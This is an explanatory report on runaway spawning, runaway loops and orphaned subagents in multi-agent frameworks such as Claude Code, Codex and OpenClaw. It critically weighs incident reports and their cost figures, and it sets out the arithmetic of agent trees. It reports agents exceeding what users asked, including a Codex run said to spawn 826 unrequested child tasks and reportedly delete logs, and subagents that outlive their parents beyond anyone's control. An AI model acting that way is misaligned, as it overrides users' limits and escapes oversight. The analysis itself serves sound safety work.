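# Runaway spawning and orphaned subagents in multi-agent AI frameworks

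## How agents start other agents, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. An agent framework is the software that runs this loop and supplies the model's tools. In many current frameworks, including those behind the coding products Claude Code and Codex, one of the tools starts another agent. The agent that uses this tool is the parent agent, and the new one is a subagent. Starting a subagent is usually called spawning.

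That tool makes two kinds of fault possible. In runaway spawning, a task keeps creating agents beyond what its user asked for or expected. An orphaned subagent keeps running after its parent has ended, with nothing waiting for its result. Both faults can occur without malice from the model or anyone else. Programmers have known similar bookkeeping bugs in ordinary computer processes for decades, but an agent also incurs charges for model calls and can edit files or send messages unsupervised.

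### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The software runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. Anthropic defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval.

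Whether the loop stops therefore depends on the model's own output. The basic loop has no step counter or timer, and Bolin notes that a single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls. If an agent keeps retrying a test that cannot pass, or two agents keep sending each other corrections, the calls continue until something outside the loop stops them. This is a runaway loop, in which a fixed set of agents repeats calls without ever reaching a stopping condition.

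The prompt also grows at every step, because each tool result is added to it. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. A long search through log files can fill that window with material nobody will need again.

### Why frameworks let agents delegate

Subagents are a common way to keep an agent's context window from filling up. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic recommends them for any side task that would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. The subagent reads the logs in its own context window and returns a summary. Subagents can also save time, since several can look into separate questions at once. They increase the bill, however, because each one makes its own model calls. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* repeats a 2025 figure that a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as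 many tokens (the units of text by which providers meter use) as an ordinary chat.

Frameworks differ in how readily they delegate. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* page as of June 2026, Codex spawns subagents only when the user explicitly asks. Claude Code delegates without being asked whenever a task matches a subagent's description. In the open-source framework OpenClaw, the default standing instructions tell an agent in the main session to delegate anything more involved than a direct reply. Users of Claude Code and OpenClaw may not know how many agents a request will start.

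A new subagent usually starts with very little information about what came before. In Claude Code, it receives its own standing instructions, the project's instruction files and a task description written by the parent, but not the parent's conversation. A fork, however, is a copy of the parent and starts with its whole history.

Subagents inherit their parent's powers much more freely than its knowledge. A Claude Code subagent gets most of the parent's tools and, by default, its permission mode. Codex gives the child the parent's sandbox, which restricts what its commands may touch, along with any choices the user has made during the session, including the `--yolo` switch, which waives approvals. *Codex source dive subagents*, a reading of the program's code, reports that the child also takes its working directory and its policy on shell environment variables, which often hold passwords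 and keys, from the parent's current turn. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can always fall back on shared login profiles, and the framework cannot yet fully isolate one agent's credentials from another's.

Budgets for subagents are mostly missing. Claude Code lets the author of a subagent set a maximum number of turns but does not require one, and the subagent's calls count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, its spawn tool accepts a time limit, which defaults to zero, meaning no limit, and has no parameter for tokens or money.

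### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent why a website's tests are failing, and the agent has a subagent read the logs. OpenClaw documents this sequence in unusual detail, so it is the main example here.

A parent agent starts a subagent when its model calls the spawn tool with a description of the task. The model can make too many of these calls. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* recounts that early versions of Anthropic's research system spawned excessive subagents for simple queries. A subtler problem arises when a spawn call fails partway. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* covers the case in which the framework returns an error without knowing whether it has registered the child. The framework then tries to cancel the child and makes at most one follow-up attempt. If it still cannot confirm the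 cancellation, it logs a warning and leaves the child's session in place. A parent that takes the error to mean that nothing started and tries again may now have two subagents on the same job, so OpenClaw's developers tell operators to inspect the first child before retrying.

If the call succeeds, the framework opens a session for the child, which is a record with its own identifier and transcript, and gives the parent a receipt without waiting for the child to finish its work. Parent and child now have separate lifetimes, so the child can be orphaned. OpenClaw separates them deliberately, and accepted children "remain independent after ordinary parent completion, yield, or timeout". Even restarting the server may not end such a child, because OpenClaw resumes interrupted subagents once it has restored the authority of the person who launched them. Other arrangements tie the two lifetimes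 together. For instance, a background task inside an external command-line program shares that program's process and stops when the program reaches its time limit.

Next, the subagent may need helper processes, such as a tool server (a small program that offers it extra tools), a browser, or a long test run in a shell. Claude Code disconnects a subagent's tool server once the last agent using it finishes. It also lets a background subagent leave a shell command running after the subagent's turn ends. OpenClaw treats commands that an agent deliberately started in the background as independent, and they keep running even after an explicit order to stop the parent. If a subagent crashes at this stage, whatever it launched may keep running.

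A subagent runs in a loop, as its parent does, and can fail to finish for the same reasons. It may also be able to start subagents of its own. Depth is the number of generations of subagents below the first agent, and fan-out is the number of children each agent starts. With fan-out *b* and depth *d*, a full tree holds *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ subagents. Five children per agent make 155 subagents over three generations and 3,905 over five. No agent in these trees starts more than five others, which is why the growth is hard to see from inside. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out. Frameworks restrict this with a concurrency cap, which limits how many agents run at once, or a total cap, which limits how many are created over the whole task. Claude Code has a concurrency cap by default but no total cap.

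When a subagent finishes, the framework has to deliver its result. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent slash command* describes automatic delivery that retries for up to 30 minutes, after which the framework marks the task as blocked and keeps the result for seven days. If a result is slow to arrive, the parent may mistake the delay for a failure and spawn a replacement while the original is still running. The parent may also end before the result arrives. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a nested background subagent that outlasts its parent reports to the main conversation, so its result still has a recipient as long as that conversation exists. OpenClaw also offers a fire-and-forget option, under which the child sends no completion message and nobody is waiting for it, even when everything works.

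The last step is cleanup. OpenClaw closes the browser tabs and processes it has tracked for the subagent, but only on what its developers call a "best-effort" basis. When detached cleanup fails, the framework retries a limited number of times and then records the run as incompletely cleaned up. It keeps the session by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* states, "A subagent run ends; a session does not." Leftovers are anything that remains after a task ends, including processes, sessions, schedules, rented machines and credentials. Storing a session costs almost nothing, but the session may not stay inactive. In Claude Code, a message from the main agent can make a finished subagent run again.

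### Telling the failures apart

A runaway loop and runaway spawning can produce the same large bill, and people often use the names interchangeably. In a runaway loop, the number of agents stays fixed, and the damage grows with time and as prompts get longer. In runaway spawning, the number of agents grows, and spending per minute can grow with it. The remedies also differ. Capping the number of agents doesn't stop two agents trapped in an exchange, and limiting each agent's turns doesn't stop it from using those turns to spawn more agents. A hard spending cap, which blocks further calls instead of only sending an alert, works on both problems but doesn't show which one occurred.

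"Orphan" also needs careful use, because it can refer to a helper process or a subagent. An orphaned helper process is a program started for an agent, such as a tool server or test run, that keeps running after the agent ends but calls no model itself. It holds memory and, on a rented machine, may keep rental charges accruing. It can only do what its code specifies, so a script that deletes old files will go on deleting them. An orphaned subagent can choose new actions, because it still calls a model and still has its tools and logins.

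A detached agent is deliberately set to keep running after the user closes the session. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* recommends the company's child agents for long-lived jobs, such as projects and documents, and lets them schedule their own future callbacks. These child agents don't have to contain a language model. A detached agent and an orphaned subagent can look identical. The difference is whether a person intended the agent to be there and still keeps track of it, and people can lose track. In Cloudflare's system, parent agents do not automatically list or control the workflows that their children start. OpenClaw uses "detached" differently, for ordinary subagents that have their own lifetimes.

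| What is running | Calls a model? | Costs money? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, with every call | Yes, through the existing agents' tools |
| Runaway spawning | Yes, from more and more agents | Yes, often at a rising rate | Yes, through each new agent's tools |
| Orphaned subagent | Yes, until its loop ends | Yes | Yes, with the access it inherited |
| Orphaned helper process | No | Only for the machine it occupies | Only as its code already dictates |
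| Detached agent | Yes, while awake | Yes | Yes, as its user intended |

Of these, the orphaned subagent is closest to ungoverned agent activity, in which agents keep acting while no person or organisation is directing them or able to stop them promptly. Whether an orphaned subagent becomes ungoverned depends largely on whether it can still be reached by a cascade stop, a stop command that passes from an agent to all its descendants.

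Attackers can also cause such loops on purpose. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* catalogues this technique in ATLAS, a list of known attacks on AI systems. The concern here is loops and orphans that arise by accident.

### How many people run agents in parallel

The best usage figures come from OpenAI's records of its own product, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed these records up to June 2026 and found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in outside organisations never ran two at once, and most of the rest peaked at two.

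Codex users were a minority. Among people in outside organisations who were active on either ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and among individuals fewer than 1% had. Use has grown quickly, though. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the organisational share at just above zero in August 2025, and Johnston and colleagues count more than five times as many weekly users on June 1, 2026 as on January 1. Figures from June are probably too low by now.

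At OpenAI, where staff face no limit on how much AI they use, running agents in parallel is already routine. Only 10.7% of the company's internal Codex users kept to one agent at a time that week, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives this figure as more than 60 hours. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that power users described being mentally fried from supervising several fast-moving streams of work at once.

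Johnston and colleagues treated each thread as an agent and measured turns in separate threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. They didn't count subagents, so their numbers show how many agents a person had running at once but give little indication of how many an agent started. Their runtime totals also exclude batch scripts and other non-interactive turns, where a stray agent could run longest without anyone noticing.

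## Reading the reports of runaway agents and their bills

OpenAI's usage figures leave out subagents and unattended runs, so most public knowledge of runaway agents comes from individual stories, such as forum posts, sales pages, and anonymized case studies. These vary widely in quality, and headline writers tend to use the same words for different faults. Four questions help to sort them: what multiplied, what the cost figure is based on, who makes the claim, and what ended the incident.

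These reports may describe growth in the number of model calls, agents or rented machines, but only growth in the number of agents counts as runaway spawning. A cost figure may come from an invoice, a usage dashboard, list prices applied to a token count, or the token count alone, and the same work can look ten or a hundred times more expensive on one basis than on another. The writer may have paid the bill, investigated it or only read about it, and some writers sell a product to people who fear a similar bill. How an incident ended shows which control worked, if any did. In the cases here where the ending is known, usually a person eventually checked or a provider refused further calls.

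### Why a token count is not a bill

An agent's framework resends the whole transcript with every call. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an analysis by the software firm Relux Works, gives the example of a 240,000-token transcript. Each further step adds another 240,000 input tokens to the count, even if the agent only reads the last 18 lines of a file. After a hundred such steps, the count has risen by 24 million, although the transcript is only slightly longer.

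Providers can make this repetition cheaper by caching. A model computes a set of internal values for every token it reads. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the cached values and compute only the new part. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached tokens, according to Relux Works, but the usage logs still count them in full.

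So if a fraction *c* of *N* input tokens comes from the cache, the charge is the same as for *N*(1 − 0.9*c*) tokens at full price. For agents, *c* is usually very high because each prompt is the previous one plus a few lines. Relux Works measured 97.8% across its archive. At that level, the 24 million tokens in the example cost as much as about 2.9 million uncached tokens.

In a forum post titled *GPT-5.6*, a Codex user described a job on July 29, 2026 that used up an entire allowance and produced nothing. The user had first reported 9.31 billion "billed tokens", but withdrew the word "billed" after finding that 97.9% of them were cached text sent again. By the formula above, the 9.31 billion tokens would cost about as much as 1.1 billion at full price.

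Even the smaller number is not a charge, because a Codex subscriber pays a flat fee and uses up a share of a limit that resets after a set period. OpenAI hasn't published the formula that turns tokens into that share, and its servers send the Codex program only a percentage and a reset time. Relux Works first wrote that cached tokens appear to count in full against a subscription. It struck the passage out after a discussion on Reddit, because the rule it had relied on covers requests per minute on OpenAI's pay-per-token service.

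The price of a given token varies too. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, posted a screenshot of his usage dashboard showing $1,305,088.81 for 30 days, a bill that OpenAI covers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that a team of three ran roughly 100 Codex instances, which reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes and wrote fixes. Together, the instances made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. Steinberger said that turning off Fast Mode, a setting with much higher prices, would have cut the cost to around $300,000. Tom's Hardware adds that a $200 monthly subscription buys $5,000 to $6,000 worth of usage at pay-per-token prices, so about 60 subscriptions, at a total of $12,000 a month, would cover the same work without Fast Mode.

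Nothing had gone wrong in that month, though the bill was far larger than any of the accidental ones below. A huge bill therefore can't show by itself that agents ran out of control. Steinberger describes the spending as research into how people would write software if tokens cost nothing. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* calls the bill the most concrete public figure for autonomous coding at scale.

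### Agents that kept calling

One of the most retold stories about runaway agents dates from 2025, when the engineer Teja Kusireddy told it in a post for the online publication Towards AI. Others have since copied and summarised it. The system researched market data with four agents, for research, analysis, verification and summaries. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes the loop. The analysis agent sent the verification agent a request for clarification and got more instructions back. It expanded its work and requested confirmation, and the verification agent requested further changes. This went on for 11 days, while the team assumed that the rising costs came from new users.

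The story describes a runaway loop in which two of the four agents exchanged messages without end. Nothing in it suggests that any agent started another.

The cost is harder to establish. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, reposts the engineer's account, which gives $127 for the first week, $18,400 for the fourth, and $47,000 in total by the time the team shut the system down. Rapidflow Automation gives $891 and $6,240 for the two middle weeks. The four weeks add up to only $25,658, so if the weekly figures are right, ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) must be wrong about the cost reaching $47,000 in four weeks. The missing $21,342 is about eight more days at the fourth week's rate, so perhaps the team only found the loop in week five or six. An invoice would show the actual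 total, but none seems to be public.

ZenML also names the company, GetOnStack. After the incident, GetOnStack spent six weeks building monitoring and cost controls for its agents, then began developing a platform for other people's agents. It therefore has a commercial reason to tell the story. But the loop itself is believable, because such a design has no way to detect when two agents have agreed.

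The same sum appeared in a different story in April 2026. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* describes an unnamed financial firm that logged in on the morning of April 1 to find a $47,000 bill from Anthropic for the previous 72 hours, during which 23 Claude Code subagents had worked unattended on a large codebase. Almost nothing else matches Kusireddy's account. Septim Labs shows no bill, and its details are inconsistent. The subagents supposedly ran over the weekend, but April 1 was a Wednesday, so a 72-hour period ending that morning began on Sunday. One heading dates the events to April 1–3, after the bill had arrived. A later passage blames the $47,000 on a team that noticed after six hours. Septim Labs was also taking reservations at the time for a $29 tool that halts expensive subagents. The figure more likely came from the earlier story, though two teams could have lost the same amount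 within a year or so. The second story shouldn't count as evidence about subagents.

The case of the accounting agent is better sourced. It comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which collects field observations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and by Google's threat researchers. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press and headlined the case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail. A global financial-services company, which Churchill doesn't name, gave an agent direct read and write access to internal billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in the company's ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the ledger held no data. The formatting tool it called on the record failed, and the agent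 repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

Churchill calls this a "recursive reasoning loop", but the story involves only one agent. "Recursive" here just means that the agent kept looping.

The rate and the price are both odd for a single agent. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and at $50,000 in total, each call cost about $3.33. Steinberger's requests averaged 17 cents, even with Fast Mode on. An agent that waits for each reply before it acts could hardly make four long model calls a second, so it may have made many at once, or much of the traffic may have gone to some other paid service. Churchill writes only of "high-cost API calls". Someone eventually caught the agent, but it is unclear what stopped it. A security firm that works on client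 incidents may well have seen the records, which makes its account more credible than an anonymous anecdote, but outsiders can't check the bill of a company they can't identify.

Relux Works gives the clearest account of how a loop starts, and it links its claims about the mechanism to Codex's public source code, so readers can check them. Codex has a goal mode, which keeps the model working towards an objective by starting a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ends. This is harmless while there is work to do, but expensive when the agent is waiting for something, such as a subagent's result. Codex gave its pause tool to only one model, `gpt-6-astra`, and goal mode counted an agent as waiting only if it had polled a live process. Other models therefore had no cheap way to wait. They checked, found nothing new and ended the turn, and goal mode immediately started another, in which they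 had to reread the whole transcript.

In the session that prompted the analysis, goal mode restarted a parent agent 173 times in 48 minutes while it waited for its child agents. Each time, the model reprocessed between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The restarts used at least 20 million tokens in total, mostly to find that the children hadn't finished. They ended when the model's provider refused further requests. The session involved several agents, but the parent made the repeated calls, so the case belongs with the loops.

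Relux Works then went through its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026. Only 52 of them ran in goal mode, but those 52 used half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Sessions in goal mode averaged about 570 million input tokens each, and the others averaged about 8 million. An hour of waiting used between 83 million and 188 million tokens, though Relux Works thinks half a million could have been enough.

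Not all of the difference is waste. People probably turn on goal mode for their longest jobs, which would have used more tokens anyway, and Relux Works counts cached tokens in full. It hasn't published the session logs, so the figure of one half is its own. But whatever the formula for cached tokens turns out to be, a subscriber would notice that the weekly limit on a $200 account ran out fifteen times over the summer, a median of 23 hours after a new window started.

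The Codex user who withdrew the word "billed" may have run into a related fault. The user counted about 25,660 model calls in a job meant to produce images, but the sessions kept checking on the state of the images and never made one. Codex also compacted its transcripts 399 times that day, replacing long transcripts with shorter summaries to make room. A session shouldn't need to do this often, yet several compacted 13 or 14 times within one minute. When the user logged out and back in, old sessions started running again. The user thinks the program was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting.

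Some of the arithmetic in the post is wrong. The user writes that one session initialised 76 times in 29.3 hours, "about once every 5.5 minutes", but that is once every 23 minutes. The post also reports about 20 hours of activity in a period that lasted less than 16 hours, according to the times it gives. These errors don't undermine the main finding, and the user kept the original logs and offered OpenAI's engineers excerpts from them.

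This case may not be a pure loop, though. The user counted about 280 session launches in some 32 hours, and the allowance had run out by about four in the morning. Large batches of the launches came through an "automation" route that had not appeared in the logs before. Some of these were certainly old sessions restarting, since 31 sessions initialised more than once. We can't tell from the post whether any were new agents that nobody had asked for.

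### An agent that kept renting machines

An agent can also multiply resources other than agents, such as cloud servers. On May 9, 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42, a hobby network where people experiment with internet routing. Its operator wanted it to scan the network. Lan Tian, a network operator who followed the episode, described it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent rented five machines from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, thinks a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The operator stopped the agent after about a day, explaining, "the cost too high and much charges on card". AWS billed the operator $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894.

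That sum is too large for five machines running for a day. It would work out to about $54 for each of the 120 machine-hours, far more than such a machine rents for. Logan Kelly, who examined the evidence for the AI company Waxell, reports the operator's explanation that the agent wrote a CloudFormation template, a file listing equipment for AWS to build, and deployed it repeatedly. This created duplicate machines and duplicate load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. Cross adds that the agent did this whenever a deployment hit an error. No itemised bill seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many duplicates there were or how long they ran.

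Kelly also notes that outsiders can check little of the story. The agent's original request and the message about the bill are either behind a login or missing from the public archive, so readers depend on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. About an hour after the shutdown, an email to the DN42 mailing list reported the bill and asked for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so the sender had some reason to make the loss look large.

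The retellings added errors. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, and under a heading about the agent resisting shutdown describes how members of DN42 tried to distract it or exhaust its context window. Those members had no access to the agent's controls, and the agent stopped when its operator decided to stop it. A Korean summary with nearly the same title as Lan Tian's post, *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, mentions that the agent created a subagent to talk in the network's chat channel. Creating one subagent for one job is ordinary delegation and doesn't explain the bill. The fault was a retry loop, but each pass through it left behind rented machines that continued to incur charges.

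### Agents that made more agents

Only one report that gives a specific large cost and shows no obvious sign of being copied from another report fits the definition of runaway spawning, and the evidence for it is poor. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex user who asked for a check of a product's interface on July 10, 2026, using GPT-5.5 at a medium setting. According to Cross, Codex created 826 child tasks without asking and switched to the more capable GPT-5.6 along the way. The work spread from the interface to login systems, usage metering, security audits and release preparations. Cross puts the cost at an estimated $78,000.

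If that is accurate, it is the fault in question, since the number of agents grew far beyond what the user had asked for. It would also contradict OpenAI's documentation, according to which, as of June, Codex spawns subagents only on explicit request. The user was running an alpha version, an early test release in which such a rule could easily break. Alternatively, something in the user's instructions may have amounted to a request to delegate. The full prompt might show whether it did, but Cross only paraphrases it.

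The $78,000 looks like an estimate made by multiplying a token count by a price, not an amount that anyone was charged. Cross reports that the token counters for a cluster of 104 child tasks added up to about 147.9 billion. Steinberger's tokens cost about 50 cents per million without Fast Mode, and at that rate 147.9 billion tokens would cost roughly $74,000, which is close to the reported figure. If the estimate was made this way, it either leaves out the other 722 tasks or treats them as almost free. Cross writes of unauthorised spending and missing bank alerts, which suggests a charge on a card, but cites no invoice.

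Most of the logs are gone. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads with their metadata but without the records of what the agents did. Cross blames the agent for deleting the rest. That seems hard to establish, because the records that would show who deleted them are also missing. Cross also doesn't explain what ended the run.

This is therefore one user's story, told secondhand by a writer who mixed up the main characters in the DN42 case. The version numbers give it a little circumstantial support. The user's Codex was version 0.144.0-alpha.4, and the user whose image job failed later that month was running 0.144.1 alongside a newer test version when the unexplained batches of sessions appeared. But the two users describe different symptoms, so this is little more than a reason to look into those versions.

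*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a first-hand report by the operator, rulestack, describes a November run in which a single prompt kept an agent working for 23 hours. The run used 3,567,236,645 tokens, of which 2.34 billion went to 22 long-lived teammates, agents that stayed on to work alongside the main one. According to the title of another post by rulestack, the agent's median run used 79.8 million tokens, 97% of them cache reads. The November run was about 45 times as large. If its cached share was similar, nearly 3.5 billion of its tokens were earlier text read again from the cache.

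Twenty-two agents is not many, but each teammate used about 106 million tokens on average, more than an entire median run. The most likely reason is that long-running teammates build up long transcripts and reread them at every step. If so, the bill depended more on how long the teammates ran than on how many there were. Whether this was runaway spawning depends on how many teammates the operator expected, and a large job could easily have called for 22.

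Septim Labs' sales post contains the purest example of spawning, in half a sentence about a test-generating agent that "recursively spawned itself" until Anthropic's servers began to throttle the whole organisation. The post gives no name, date, cost or count, so readers can't check the story.

### How the cases sort

Most of the cases are loops. The accounting agent, Codex's goal mode and Kusireddy's two agents all repeated calls without adding agents, and the failed image job probably did too. The DN42 agent repeated deployments, which increased the number of machines. The only specific report of costly runaway spawning that a careful reader might accept is the one about 826 child tasks, and its source is a second-hand article about an estimate.

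Evidence tends to be better for small sums. In one of the best-documented cases, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user confirmed an unwanted charge of $453 from a billing export. No public invoice exists for the larger accidental sums.

Incident surveys don't help much with spawning either. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera went through more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents had harmed a business. It classed 137 of these as real-world damage. Financial harm accounts for 19 of the 137 in the text but 10 in the chart. That category includes trading agents that lost capital, so the number of runaway bills must be smaller still. It also doesn't separate loops from spawning. Companies have little reason to publicise such losses, though, so the true number could be much higher.

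Agents do sometimes spawn too many subagents, although the evidence of expensive cases is thin. Anthropic's developers admitted that their own early research system did this, and they had no reason to invent an embarrassing fault. But no reported case includes both an invoice and a record of which agent started which.

| Case | What multiplied | Basis of the cost figure | Who says so | What ended it | Kind and quality of evidence |
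|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents exchanging requests, 2025 | Calls | $47,000, but the weekly figures reach only $25,658 | The engineer, via Data Party THU, Rapidflow Automation and ZenML | The team shut it down | Loop; believable, sum uncertain |
| Accounting agent | Calls | About $50,000 in cloud charges | Mandiant, via Churchill and Pogorelec | Someone caught it | Loop; credible source, unnamed company |
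| Codex goal mode | Calls | Token counts, mostly cached | Relux Works, from its own logs | The provider refused further calls | Loop; public code, unpublished logs |
| Failed image job in Codex | Calls and session restarts | 9.31 billion tokens, 97.9% cached | The user, in *GPT-5.6* | The allowance ran out | Probably a loop; first-hand, with some slips |
| DN42 scan | Rented machines | $6,531 bill, reduced to $1,894 | Lan Tian and the operator | The operator stopped it | Repeated deployment; no itemised bill |
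| Claude Code turn with 22 teammates | Tokens used by long-lived agents | 3.57 billion tokens | The operator, rulestack | Unclear; it ran for 23 hours | Perhaps only a large job; first-hand |
| 826 child tasks in Codex | Agents | $78,000, an estimate | One user, via Cross | Unknown | Runaway spawning if accurate; weak |
| 23 Claude Code subagents, 2026 | Agents, supposedly | $47,000, the same sum as in the 2025 story | Septim Labs, which sells a remedy | Unknown | Probably a reused figure; disregard |
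| Steinberger's 100 Codex instances | Agents, on purpose | $1.3 million on a usage dashboard | Steinberger, via Tom's Hardware | Nothing needed to | Deliberate heavy use; good |

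## Limiting how many agents one task can create

Reliable reports of runaway spawning are scarce, but simple arithmetic shows how fast a tree of agents can grow. With the first agent included, a full tree with fan-out *b* and depth *d* holds

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

agents. To get the short form, multiply the sum by *b* and subtract the original, which cancels everything except *b*ᵈ⁺¹ and 1. It works for any *b* above 1. If each agent starts exactly one other, the tree is just a chain of *d* + 1 agents.

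If each agent creates two children, the twelfth generation below the first agent has 4,096 agents and the whole tree has 8,191. If every agent took a minute to read its task before delegating, that generation would appear twelve minutes after the first agent started. With five children per agent, the tree has 31 agents after two generations and 156 after three.

### How a task gets handed on without end

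A tree like this can start by accident if subagents have the spawn tool and a reason to use it. Many systems give subagents the tool by design. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), every new agent inherits the same delegation tool. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent has the same tools and the same ability to plan and spawn as its parent. Anthropic also lets Claude Code's subagents spawn by default.

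Instructions to delegate can spread in the same way, because most Claude Code subagents load the project's instruction files. If a developer writes in one of these files that the agent should delegate any complex job, a subagent two generations down receives that instruction too, even though the developer probably meant it only for the main conversation.

Suppose an agent receives a complex job and passes it to a subagent in nearly the user's own words. If the subagent is also instructed to delegate complex jobs, it will delegate too. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes the result as an infinite chain of agents that never do any work. Only the newest agent in such a chain is active. But if each agent splits the job into "investigate" and "fix", and both halves still look complex to the agents that receive them, the number of new agents doubles with every generation.

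*LACUNA* (2026) describes a programming system in which the code an agent writes can itself call agents. It warns that a complex task and an accidental infinite recursion can look the same from outside, so the system counts how deeply the calls are nested and lets the caller set a maximum depth. The caller can also set no limit and rely on the model to stop.

### What nesting is good for

Frameworks could avoid the problem by not letting subagents start other agents. The main argument against this is that the first agent often can't know in advance how a job divides. For example, FIRMHIVE, the system in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, analyses firmware, the software built into a device. When an agent delegates, it specifies an object, such as a directory, file or function, and a goal for analysing it. An agent that opens a directory and finds two files worth examining can start an agent for each,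 and those agents can start others for individual functions. Anthropic suggests a smaller use, in which a subagent reviewing code starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds.

Nesting also reduces how much each agent has to fit in its context window. In OpenClaw, each parent combines its children's reports into one and sends it to its own parent. If 125 workers each sent a 2,000-token summary to a single parent, that parent would have to read 250,000 tokens. If the workers were instead the third generation of a tree with five children per agent, and every combined report were also 2,000 tokens long, no agent would read more than 10,000 tokens of reports.

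Measured benefits are easier to find for running agents in parallel than for nesting them. Moonshot, quoted by Willison, says its model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. That is the developer's best case, and it doesn't show that any of the subagents created subagents of their own.

In a more careful comparison, Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt, a coding agent made by their company, Voltropy, against Claude Code on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires reasoning over very long inputs. Both systems used Opus 4.6 as their main model. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead on inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt led at every length from 32,000 up, by as much as 12.6 points at 512,000. The averages exclude tasks on which the model had recognised the test data, and including them reduces Volt's lead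 to 2.3 points.

Volt leads because of a tool that applies one prompt to every item in a list while ordinary software handles the repetition. For OOLONG, each item needed only a single model call with no tools, so no item needed its own agent. The result is good evidence for dividing up long inputs but provides little evidence about whether subagents should have their own subagents.

Spawning also increases token use. In *AgentSpawn* (2026), a system that creates subagents during long programming tasks, average use rose from 87,000 tokens per task with a single agent to 134,000 with spawning, an increase of 54%. The paper's analysis suggests that a new agent is worthwhile only when the subtask would take a single agent more than 15 minutes, so an agent would probably do better to run a two-minute search itself than to delegate it.

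A framework can decide whether a request needs more than one agent before it starts any. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10, based on its length, the number of requirements, the fields of knowledge and tools involved, and the depth of reasoning. Requests below a threshold go to a single agent. This cut the computation wasted on wrongly assigned tasks by 23%. However, the score depends on wording. A request to "list" something gets 3 for reasoning depth, while a request to "design" it gets 9. Because reasoning depth has a weight of 0.2, changing the verb moves the total by 1.2 points. The threshold makes a trivial question less likely to start a tree of agents, but it doesn't limit a tree that has already started.

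### What each limit misses

A depth limit caps the exponent in the formula, and frameworks can enforce it by withholding the spawn tool. Claude Code removes the tool from a subagent at the limit, so the subagent has to do the work itself. A fork, which is a subagent that copies its parent's whole conversation, keeps the tool, but calling it at the limit returns an error. OpenClaw applies the current limit even to existing sessions, so an operator can lower it during a runaway to take the spawn tool away from subagents that already have it.

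But a depth limit doesn't restrict how many subagents one agent can start. Codex has an experimental tool that, according to OpenAI, reads a spreadsheet file and starts one subagent for each row. A file with 3,000 rows would produce 3,000 subagents, all at depth 1. Ehrlich and Blackman built a similar tool that starts a full subagent for each line of a file, with no limit on the file's length. In both systems the model makes one tool call and the framework creates all the agents, so the parent's transcript would show a single request.

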